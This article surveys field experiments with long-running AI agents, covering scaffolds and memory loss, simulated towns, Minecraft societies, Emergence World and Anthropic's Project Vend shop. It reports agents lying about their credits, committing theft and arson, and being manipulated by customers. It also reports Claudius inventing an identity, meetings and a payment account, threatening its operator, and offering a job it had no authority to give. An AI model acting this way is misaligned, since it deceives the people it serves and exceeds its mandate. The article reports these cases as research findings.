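# Field experiments with long-running autonomous AI agents

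## What these experiments are and how a long-running agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model's output can request an action, such as sending an email or placing a trade. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. Most agents work on one task for minutes or hours. Since 2024, companies, researchers and hobbyists have also left agents running for days, weeks or months with real money and accounts. Some have managed shops, and others have traded cryptocurrency or organised public events.

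A field experiment of this kind lasts days or longer. The agent's goal is open-ended, such as making a profit, so the task has no set end point and no answer key. The stakes are real because the agent deals with people, money or platforms that the researchers do not fully control. The term "experiment" is used more loosely here than in medicine or economics, where it usually implies a comparison between groups. Many of these runs have one setting, one attempt and no control group.

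Unlike a field experiment, a benchmark gives a model many short, fixed tasks and scores the answers automatically, so that anyone can repeat the test and compare models. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) compare evaluations on five dimensions: whether live users or services are involved, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in, and whether the researchers read the agent's logs closely or rely on a single score. They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Developers can train a model for any task precise enough to grade automatically, which inflates its score, while a capable agent can fail a test because a website showed it a CAPTCHA. Their category of open-world evaluations is broader than field experiments, since it also includes long projects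 in which the agents don't deal with outside people, such as an agent playing Pokémon or a team of agents writing a compiler.

In a laboratory simulation, researchers create the environment as well as the task. In *SlowLab* (2026), for example, agents plan a year of greenhouse experiments on tomatoes simulated by a computer model that uses old weather records. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues describe running a simulated economy of 36,651 trading agents and then a live market, DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency. The researchers do not count the simulation as evidence of reliable trading, because its currency was worthless outside it. In the live market, agents paid a fee on every trade and could not reverse it.

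A field experiment can include simulated parts. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers, goods and money were real, but the agent's email tool could not send real emails. The wholesaler was Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, and nobody told the agent this.

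A field experiment differs from an ordinary product mostly in its purpose. Kapoor and colleagues discuss Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser. The setting was real, but the main aim was to ship fixes, and the researchers would count such work as an evaluation only if someone documented the agent's role systematically and publicly. Andon Labs' founders seem to have opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent named Luna, mainly to see what would happen. The shop looks more like a business, but SFist (2026) reported that the founders do not expect it to be lucrative.

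### One cycle of the loop

A long-running agent consists of a model and the software around it, which is called the scaffold or, by some developers, the harness. The scaffold includes instructions, tools, memory and checks. The agent may run for a month, but the model works only in separate calls, which the scaffold makes thousands of times. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so all continuity comes from the text the scaffold gives it at the start of each one.

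A hypothetical agent that keeps an office fridge stocked with drinks stays idle until something starts it, such as a customer's message or a heartbeat, a timer that goes off at regular intervals. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* describes this timer in one widely configurable scaffold. By default, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt every 30 minutes, with instructions to read a short checklist file, follow it, and answer with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that answer, and the agent goes idle again.

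Waking an agent costs money even when it has nothing to do. Kapoor and colleagues had an OpenClaw agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. They shortened the interval between wake-ups to five minutes. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking for Apple's reply over ten days cost about $975.

Once the fridge agent is awake, the scaffold assembles the text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions: keep the fridge full, do not spend more than $200 without asking, the supplier delivers on Tuesdays. It then lists the tools, the notes the agent saved to memory earlier, and the most recent messages and actions. In *SlowLab*, each call includes only the task, the tools, a digest of the current state, the last six turns in full, and a notebook of 2,000 characters, roughly a page of print. The model sees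 an observation from seven turns ago only if it is in the digest or the notebook.

The model now responds with a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format that means "check the stock". It can affect the fridge only through such calls. The scaffold reads the line, queries the inventory system and adds the result, "five cans of cola left", to the history. A malformed line has no effect on the outside world. In DX Terminal Pro, the software rejected such output before it reached the market.

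After receiving the stock figure, the model orders 24 cans by email. The supplier confirms the order and says delivery will be this Thursday. The agent saves a note, "Ordered 24 cola on Monday", and stops until the next heartbeat.

### Where information gets lost

The note left out Thursday. On Monday this does no harm, because the supplier's email is still in the recent history. The trouble starts when the history no longer fits into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On every call,

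system prompt and tools + memory notes + history ≤ context window

and only the history grows with every action. Suppose that the window holds 200,000 tokens, that the instructions, tools and notes take up 10,000, and that each action adds 1,500. The window is full after about 126 actions. An agent that takes 40 actions a day gets there on its fourth day, and a shop is supposed to run for months.

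*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes three of the ways a scaffold can make room in the context window. Clearing deletes old tool results but keeps a record of each call, so the agent can repeat the call if it needs the data. Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary that the model writes. Memory notes are stored outside the window, and the agent reads them back in later.

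He also shows that summaries can lose details. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, which would have overrun a 200,000-token window after three turns. With compaction switched on, the agent continued from a summary of about 2,800 tokens. He then searched the summary for six details from the documents. It contained all three main facts but none of the three figures from the appendix tables. He chose the details expecting this result and ran the test only once, so it illustrates the loss but does not measure how often it happens. He also notes that models retrieve facts less accurately as the amount of text in the window grows, so recall can suffer before the window is full.

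In the fridge example, suppose the context window fills on Tuesday night and the scaffold starts a fresh session with only the notes. On Wednesday morning the agent finds no cola. Its note shows an order on Monday and its instructions list Tuesday as delivery day, so it concludes that the order was lost and buys another 24 cans. The agent's reasoning is sound, but it lacks a fact from an email it read two days earlier.

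A wrong note does more damage than an incomplete one. If the agent had written "24 cola delivered", it might now be asking the staff who took them. The agent also bases new notes partly on old ones, so small memory failures build up over weeks.

The AI Village is a group of agents that pursue public goals together. According to its operators, the scaffold prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down everything it wants to remember, then adds this to the agent's existing notes and starts a new session. When the notes grow too long, the agent must shorten them. The agent therefore keeps a fact only if it writes the fact down and then retains it each time it shortens the notes.

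The scaffold can do all this and still keep the original record. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* distinguishes the session, a complete log of everything that happened, from the context window, which holds only what the scaffold puts there. It argues that the scaffold should keep the full log and let the agent fetch parts of it, because nobody can know in advance which details a later step will need. AI Village agents can use a similar search tool to ask another model about past events, and that model sees the full transcript of the period. Such retrieval helps only an agent that suspects it has forgotten something, and the fridge agent had no reason to suspect that. Keeping the full log also lets researchers who read it afterwards see a mistake that the agent had no way of seeing.

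### Three meanings of "autonomous"

People call nearly all of these agents autonomous, but the word doesn't distinguish between who sets the goal, who chooses each action, and who carries out the acts that require a body or legal personhood. An agent can have full control over one of these and none over another.

People set most of the agents' goals. Anthropic used a system prompt to tell its shopkeeping agent to generate profits. The AI Village's operators usually post a new goal each Monday, though in some weeks they let the agents pick their own. In DX Terminal Pro, each user set five sliders, including trade size and appetite for risk, and wrote a strategy in plain language.

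The agents have the most freedom in choosing actions, though the limits vary considerably between experiments. In DX Terminal Pro, only the agents could choose ordinary trades, but their options were to buy, sell or observe, and the software blocked any trade above a set size. AI Village agents need approval before they contact a stranger. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the shop's second phase, explains that the company withheld any means of payment so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything.

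Operators also intervene while the agents run, and it is easy to understate how often. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in the AI Village as setup only, but the Village's operators describe one to four steering messages in a typical week, and from April to August 2025 any viewer could write to the agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions "regular intervention from the Andon Labs team" in running its agents. Kapoor and colleagues want experimenters to record when, why and how people intervene, because without such a record an outsider can hardly tell who decided on a given action.

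People perform most of the physical and legal acts. Andon Labs' employees restocked the office shop for an hourly fee paid from the agent's budget. At Andon Café in Stockholm, human baristas make and serve the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company, not the agent, formally employs the shop's staff. Trading is the exception, since software can complete a cryptocurrency trade without human help.

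These distinctions help in judging claims like those Luna made in *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days into the run. The agent wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, that it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks, and that it owns the outcomes. The claim about daily decisions may well be right, though an agent's description of its own freedom is weak evidence without the logs. The claim about outcomes is wrong in the ordinary sense of the words, because Andon Labs still has to pay the lease if the shop fails.

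### The main cases

Most of the information below comes from the people who ran the experiments. The end date for Andon Market is open because the agent was still managing the shop in August 2026, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

| Case | Dates and length | Models | Money at stake | Who could talk to the agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
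| Project Vend, phase one: office shop | Spring 2025, about a month | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The shop's cash balance; starting sum undisclosed | Anthropic employees, Andon Labs | Anthropic |
| Project Vend, phase two: shops in three cities | 2025, several months | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The shops' cash and stock | Anthropic employees; later, Wall Street Journal reporters | Anthropic |
| AI Village: public goals | Weekdays since 1 April 2025 | Four agents at first, later more than 15, from several developers | No business capital; running costs of about $10,000 a month | Any viewer until August 2025; since then mainly people who email | AI Village |
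| Andon Market: boutique | Since April 2026, on a three-year lease | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch | Up to $100,000 | Staff, suppliers, local artists | SFist, Luna |
| Andon Café: coffee shop | Since mid-April 2026, no fixed end | Google's Gemini | A starting budget from Andon Labs | Job applicants, staff | Daily Sabah, Fortune |
| DX Terminal Pro: trading | 21 days; results published April 2026 | Qwen3-235B, the same for all agents | More than 5,000 ether (a cryptocurrency) from users | Each agent's owner, through sliders and written strategies | Barton and colleagues |

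Other cases have less to do with business. Freysa was a game in which strangers tried to talk an agent into handing over a prize. Truth Terminal was an agent with a social media account, and Moltbook is a social network built for agents.

The models column matters when comparing rows. Anthropic's shop began on Sonnet 3.7, and Andon Market opened about a year later on Sonnet 4.6, with different tools and a different job. A difference in their results could come from the model, the tools or the job.

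## Simulated towns and Minecraft societies

Before anyone gave an agent a shop to run, researchers put groups of agents in game worlds, where they had homes, jobs and neighbours but no real money. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with Smallville, a simulated town modelled on the computer game The Sims. Twenty-five agents lived there for two game days, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model used in ChatGPT at the time. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent's job and relationships and left most of the rest to the software. The run took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

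The researchers wanted the agents' behaviour to look believable to a human observer, which is a different standard from earning a profit. They also note that phrases like "the agent decided" are shorthand and do not imply human-like agency. The same caution applies to the later experiments.

### How a Smallville agent remembers and plans

Each agent had a memory stream, a list of everything it had seen and done, written in plain sentences with the time attached. The full list did not fit into the context window, and when the researchers tried summarising it, the agents gave bland answers. So the scaffold scored every memory against the current situation and showed the model only the highest-ranked ones:

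score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) that the language model assigns when the scaffold stores the memory. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation, which the scaffold calculates by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The scaffold rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 across the agent's memories. The researchers set all the weights (the α's) to 1.

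Suppose that Isabella, an agent who works at the town's café, is thinking about what she still has to do for a party. An hour ago she saw that the refrigerator was empty. Thirty hours ago her friend Maria agreed to help decorate. Suppose also that her memories range from 0 to 48 hours since last use and that their importance ratings range from 1 to 9. With invented figures for importance and relevance, the two memories score as follows:

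| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator is empty (1 hour ago, rated 3) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| Maria will help decorate (30 hours ago, rated 7) | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

Maria's promise scores higher than the refrigerator only because of relevance. On the other two terms alone, the refrigerator scores 1.23 and the promise 1.10.

This design would probably have helped the hypothetical fridge agent, because the scaffold looks up related memories automatically, even if the agent doesn't suspect it has forgotten something. Retrieval can still fail. One Smallville agent, Tom, remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he wasn't sure there was a party.

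Reflection is the first of two further mechanisms that build on the memory stream. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold gives the model the latest 100 memories and has it list questions they could answer. The scaffold then retrieves memories relevant to those questions, has the model draw conclusions from them, and adds the conclusions to the stream. The researchers asked Klaus, a student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he named the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, though they barely talked, but with reflection he named Maria, who shares his interest in research.

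The second mechanism is planning. The model outlines the day in five to eight blocks, breaks these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan in response to events. If the scaffold prompted the model only for what Klaus should do at that moment, he would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00.

### How the news spread and what the ratings measured

At the start, only Isabella knew about her plan to hold a Valentine's Day party, and only an agent called Sam knew that he was running for mayor. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers traced each agent's knowledge to a conversation in its memory, which showed that none had made it up. Isabella invited twelve agents and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments. The other four expressed interest when asked but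 never added the party to their plans.

The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simulation as "largely unscripted, but not fully", which seems right. The researchers gave Isabella her intention to hold the party. They also wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her description, and Maria invited Klaus. Isabella's job at the café helped too, because many agents went there for lunch. The model and its scaffold produced the steps in between, from the invitations to five agents arriving on time. But the researchers did not rerun the town with simpler agents, so nobody knows how much of this depended on reflection or planning.

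They did test those parts in another way. An ablation removes one component of a system to find out what it contributes. Here, 100 people watched replays of an agent's life and ranked five sets of interview answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings similar to those in chess:

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflection | 26.88 |
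| Agent without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid online worker playing the agent | 22.95 |
| Agent without access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the two lowest rows. The workers were not professional writers, and Park and colleagues included them only as a check on basic competence, so the results don't show that the agents were more convincing than people. All the agent versions also drew on memories from the same full run, so the ratings measure how well each version answered questions about two days in Smallville, not how well it would have behaved during them.

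### Roles, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the AI startup Altera, placed much larger groups of agents in Minecraft, an open-ended video game in which players gather materials and craft objects. Players can move and talk at the same time, so an agent's speech and actions can conflict if they come from separate model calls. In the paper's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's chat module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob starts mining as if he had the pickaxe.

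The PIANO architecture runs ten modules in parallel, including memory, goal setting and speech. All of them read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. One module, the cognitive controller, receives a filtered part of this record, makes the main decision and broadcasts it to the other modules, so that what the agent says matches what it does.

The researchers report that their agents took on specialised roles, changed their tax laws by vote and spread a religion. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality.

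To study roles, the researchers put 30 agents with identical personalities in a village for 20 minutes and told them to create an efficient community. The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept to them. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences. In comparison runs without the module that tracks what other agents are doing, the roles were more alike and kept changing. This is decent evidence that agents divide up work better when they have information about each other. They may have kept to their roles partly because the prompt told them to keep their current subgoal unless they had already accomplished it. The role labels are also loose. GPT-4o assigned them from the agents' stated goals, and it called one agent that was planning a semi-automated farm an engineer, though the researchers concede that "farmer" would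 have fitted as well.

The tax experiment had the best controls. A law required twenty-five agents to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest whenever they received a signal, but no police enforced it. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and the group could amend the law halfway through each 20-minute run. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments dropped from 20% to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners had the opposite effect. Payments stayed constant when the researchers froze the law. With stripped-down agents, payments rose regardless of which side was campaigning. The researchers ran each condition four times.

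The written law changed what agents paid, but agents receive the law as text, and developers train language models to follow written instructions. The campaigners succeeded partly because of their prompts, which told the anti-tax side that 5–10% was the right rate. Every condition included campaigners, so the experiment doesn't show how the other agents would vote without them.

The religion claim is the weakest. It rests on a single run of 500 agents, with no comparison run. Twenty of the agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts included the phrase "cannot help but continue to invite others". Ahn and colleagues counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. An agent that declined to join would therefore count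 as a convert if it used any of these words. Agents could move up from non-convert to indirect or direct convert but never back down, so the total could not fall. The result shows that a topic raised constantly by 20 agents enters other agents' conversations, but not that any agent adopted a belief.

The runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server and left some agents unresponsive, so the researchers based their cultural results on the 500-agent run. They also point out that their models learned from human writing, so these societies cannot show how institutions such as democracy or money would arise from nothing.

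### Worlds that run for weeks

The best-documented of the later runs had fewer agents but lasted much longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The roles and rules were the same in every copy, and only the models differed. The agents had more than 120 tools, received live weather and news, and could pass laws with a 70% majority. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and an agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it.

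The crime totals in the table below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company behind the project. The other figures come from the paper. "Verified deceptions" are false statements that the researchers could check against the world's records.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
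| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The crime totals are approximate at best. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, not 352.

The agents' prompts offer a simpler explanation for the amount of crime than the one the makers gave. They told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict and use "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" to "take what you can". Every agent's instructions listed punching as a way to restore its influence, one of the needs it had to keep up, before adding that violence was criminal. The researchers also deliberately included tools for theft and arson, to create moral dilemmas. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers' explanation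 is that the models had ample time to evolve distinct traits. That fits poorly with the Grok world, where the first punches came within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

All five worlds used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the differences between them. The differences probably reflect the models, and the company reports that repeated runs gave broadly similar results. However, Akkil and colleagues published figures from one run per world, mostly with the cheaper models in each developer's range, and they say the results are not a ranking. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, nevertheless had a headline calling Claude the safest.

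The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they also had the highest number of verified deceptions in the table. In all 18 cases, an agent claimed to have run out of credits when records showed it still had some. The count overstates the number of separate lies, because a lie told to five other agents counts five times.

The researchers also argue that agents pick up norms from those around them. Their main example is Kade, a Claude agent that committed no violations in the Claude world but committed one act of intimidation and two thefts in the mixed world. All three targeted a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice, so this looks at least as much like retaliation as like learning. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed world as among themselves, but they held only three of the ten roles there, and none of them was the conflict mediator.

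*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent society of tens of thousands of agents that is open to the public. Human users can set the agents' goals and send them commands. The researchers analysed 555,402 market records and found some patterns that also occur in real markets, such as occasional extreme price changes. They also found that better-educated agents were richer, with a rank correlation of 0.648. This is partly to be expected, because the platform reserves some occupations for agents with enough education. The researchers' controlled tests, with 80 agents per version, are better evidence about the scaffold. In these tests, breaking a long-term goal into parallel branches helped agents substantially on complex tasks.

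SpaceMolt is an online space game that agents play while humans observe and coach them. SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) reports more than 1,600 registered agents by mid-February. The developers shipped 99 updates in the 18 days it covers, which makes it hard to separate changes in the agents from changes in the game.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) has the most careful design. The researchers run the same world of 50 agents repeatedly. When they want to question an agent, they question a copy, so that the original has no memory of the interview. Over time, most communication in these worlds comes to take place within lasting pairs of agents.

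### Leaving the simulation

The agents in Smallville all ran on the same model, and the researchers noticed that its training made them overly cooperative. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, not even a professional networking event. This did little harm among equally cooperative neighbours, but a customer who wants a discount can exploit the same tendency. Park and colleagues also warned of "memory hacking", in which someone talks an agent into remembering an event that never happened, though nobody in Smallville had a reason to try it.

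Mistakes also became harder to undo once agents had real budgets. When all the agents in one of the Emergence worlds died, the researchers lost some computing fees and could start again. An agent that overpays a real supplier may not get the money back.

The firmest findings above come from running a simulated world again with one thing changed, such as a frozen tax law or a missing module. Experimenters can't rerun a month in a real shop with the same customers and a different model, because the customers remember the first month and some of them will have learned which tricks work on the agent.

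## Project Vend: an agent runs an office shop

Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and managed a shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. Staff started trying to trick the agent as soon as they could message it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* includes Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

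Andon Labs had already published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from 2026, the company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they built the first version of the shop in about three days by replacing the simulated parts of Vending-Bench's code. They expected the agent to study sales figures, restock what sold well and try out new snacks. If a customer asked for something unusual, they wanted it to wait to see whether, say, five others did too. Instead it tried to get whatever people asked for, and odd special orders over Slack, the office messaging service, became the main attraction.

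### A month at a loss

The system prompt told the agent that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The prompt also gave practical details, such as how many items fit in the machine and what Andon Labs charged per hour for restocking. The agent could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers, change prices at the checkout and email suppliers. Its messages to wholesalers secretly went to Andon Labs first, a step Lewis-Kraus calls a precaution in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*.

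The agent did some of the work well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started taking pre-orders after an employee suggested the idea, and it turned down requests for harmful or sensitive items.

The agent was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

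The worst losses came from cubes of tungsten, a dense metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It then bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports that the cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17% on one day in April.

Customers also talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and many others used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase.

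Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop's balance fell from $1,000 at the start to under $800 at the end. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run an office vending business.

### The identity episode of 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent's replies turned hostile, and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

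Lewis-Kraus adds details of what appears to be the same dispute. The agent emailed Andon Labs' management to complain about an employee's tone, and said it had phoned the company's main office. Backlund replied that Andon Labs had no main office and that the agent seemed to have hallucinated the call. The agent then claimed it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. In Anthropic's account, it said it had gone there to sign the original contract.

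On the morning of 1 April, the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, but presumably none arrived, because its email tool could not send real emails.

Because it was April 1, the agent could explain its behavior as the result of an April Fools' joke. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, which never took place, at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person. The agent gave this explanation to the baffled staff, stopped claiming to be human and went back to work.

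Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive. For instance, according to its instructions, the agent communicated with people by email, but it was really using Slack, and it discovered this. The deception may have contributed to the episode, but nobody has tested whether it did.

The agent's later claims may have tended to fit its earlier ones because each false claim stayed in its history. For example, claiming to sign a contract in person implies having a body. The agent may have recovered in the same way, since the meeting it invented gave it a story in which its earlier claims were wrong.

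### A happy hour with a $1 Cybertruck

Andon Labs also had shops like this in other offices, and by August 2025 it had seven vending machines at AI and related companies. The machines had used six models and taken more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

One of these agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders, so it agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. This left him about $49,000 to spend, though he had paid the shop no cash.

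When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance. It put the cost of the orders at about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, and eventually cancelled them. Andon Labs found that a reminder about profit, from its own staff or a well-meaning customer, often got an agent to focus on profit again, so these shops' results depended partly on who was chatting with the agent.

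### New tools and required checks

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company did not train a model for shopkeeping or add special defences against manipulation. It rewrote the instructions and added tools, most of which addressed a specific failure from phase one:

| Addition | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Records of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | The agent lost track of past dealings |
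| Purchase cost shown for every item in stock | It sold items below cost |
| Web browser for suppliers' prices and delivery times | It did little research |
| Payment links | Customers could order and then not pay |
| Required checks of price and delivery time before a quote | It gave low prices and optimistic dates |

Backlund says in Latent Space that they also split the agent into parallel branches that shared some memory, because a single agent jumping between ten Slack conversations had given customers poor service.

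The shop also expanded, with a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic concedes that the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The agents also needed a great deal of human support, partly to get them out of bad deals, so the profits do not show how the shops would have done without that help.

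Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. In phase one, the agent would immediately quote a low price when it received a request. In phase two, its instructions made it research the price and delivery time first. The quoted prices and waits increased but were more realistic. Anthropic compares these checks to bureaucracy, in which checklists serve as institutional memory and keep employees from repeating common mistakes. The comparison suits an agent particularly well because a procedure in the system prompt doesn't depend on the agent's own notes.

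This is still a judgement by the people who ran the shop. They changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months and did not publish separate tests of each change.

### An agent as CEO

Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a manager, a CEO agent named Seymour Cash. According to Petersson, Claudius wasn't prioritising the shop's finances, so they prompted Seymour Cash as strongly as they could to focus on profit. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel set up for the two agents.

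After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these costs the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs it only part. The CEO agent denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The fall in discounts was also partly due to better prompts and to customers getting tired of asking. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of the CEO agent.

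Backlund says the CEO agent became less strict over time. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and the CEO agent would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents took the same position. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots.

Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had been messaging each other all night. In one exchange, the CEO agent declared "eternal transcendence" and claimed that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from $0 to $527 plus an infinite pipeline of sales on four continents. When Andon Labs grouped all the messages by meaning, a language model labelled one cluster as religious and existential.

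These exchanges wasted money on model fees, and the same habit could interfere with work. Andon Labs describes a CEO agent at one of its shops waiting for staff to handle some refunds. After half an hour without a reply, its reasoning was full of the words "apocalypse" and "annihilation", and it was creating many practically meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, according to Andon Labs, agents that wrote like this stopped using their tools efficiently.

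Petersson guesses that when two agents talk for hours, their context windows fill with each other's messages, and both then drift back towards the agreeable assistant behaviour they were trained for. More forceful prompts eventually stopped most of the night-time rambling.

A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered custom products such as T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball, and many of them sold at a decent profit. It even made money on some types of tungsten cube, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself. Anthropic attributes this success partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The CEO agent, by contrast, mostly had to approve or reject Claudius's decisions, which required judgement that both agents lacked.

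### Onions, a security guard and an election

The improved agents handled honest customers fairly well but remained easy to mislead. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. If onions rose to $0.80, for example, the shop would owe $60. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

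Another employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius first proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, though it could not find out who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone. When a colleague pointed out both problems, it replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

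The CEO agent nearly lost the job to a human before it started. Claudius organised a vote on what to call the new CEO, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it. After the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected CEO. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to retake control. Petersson remembers the human CEO resigning the next day. He also recalls a voter persuading Claudius that Apple's chief executive had pledged all his employees' votes, which added 164,000 votes for one suggestion.

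Andon Labs reports a more serious trick from its network of machines. Its software showed the agents only a customer's display name. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody lost money, because a person still had to approve the purchase. In all of these cases, people caught the mistake, not the other agents.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

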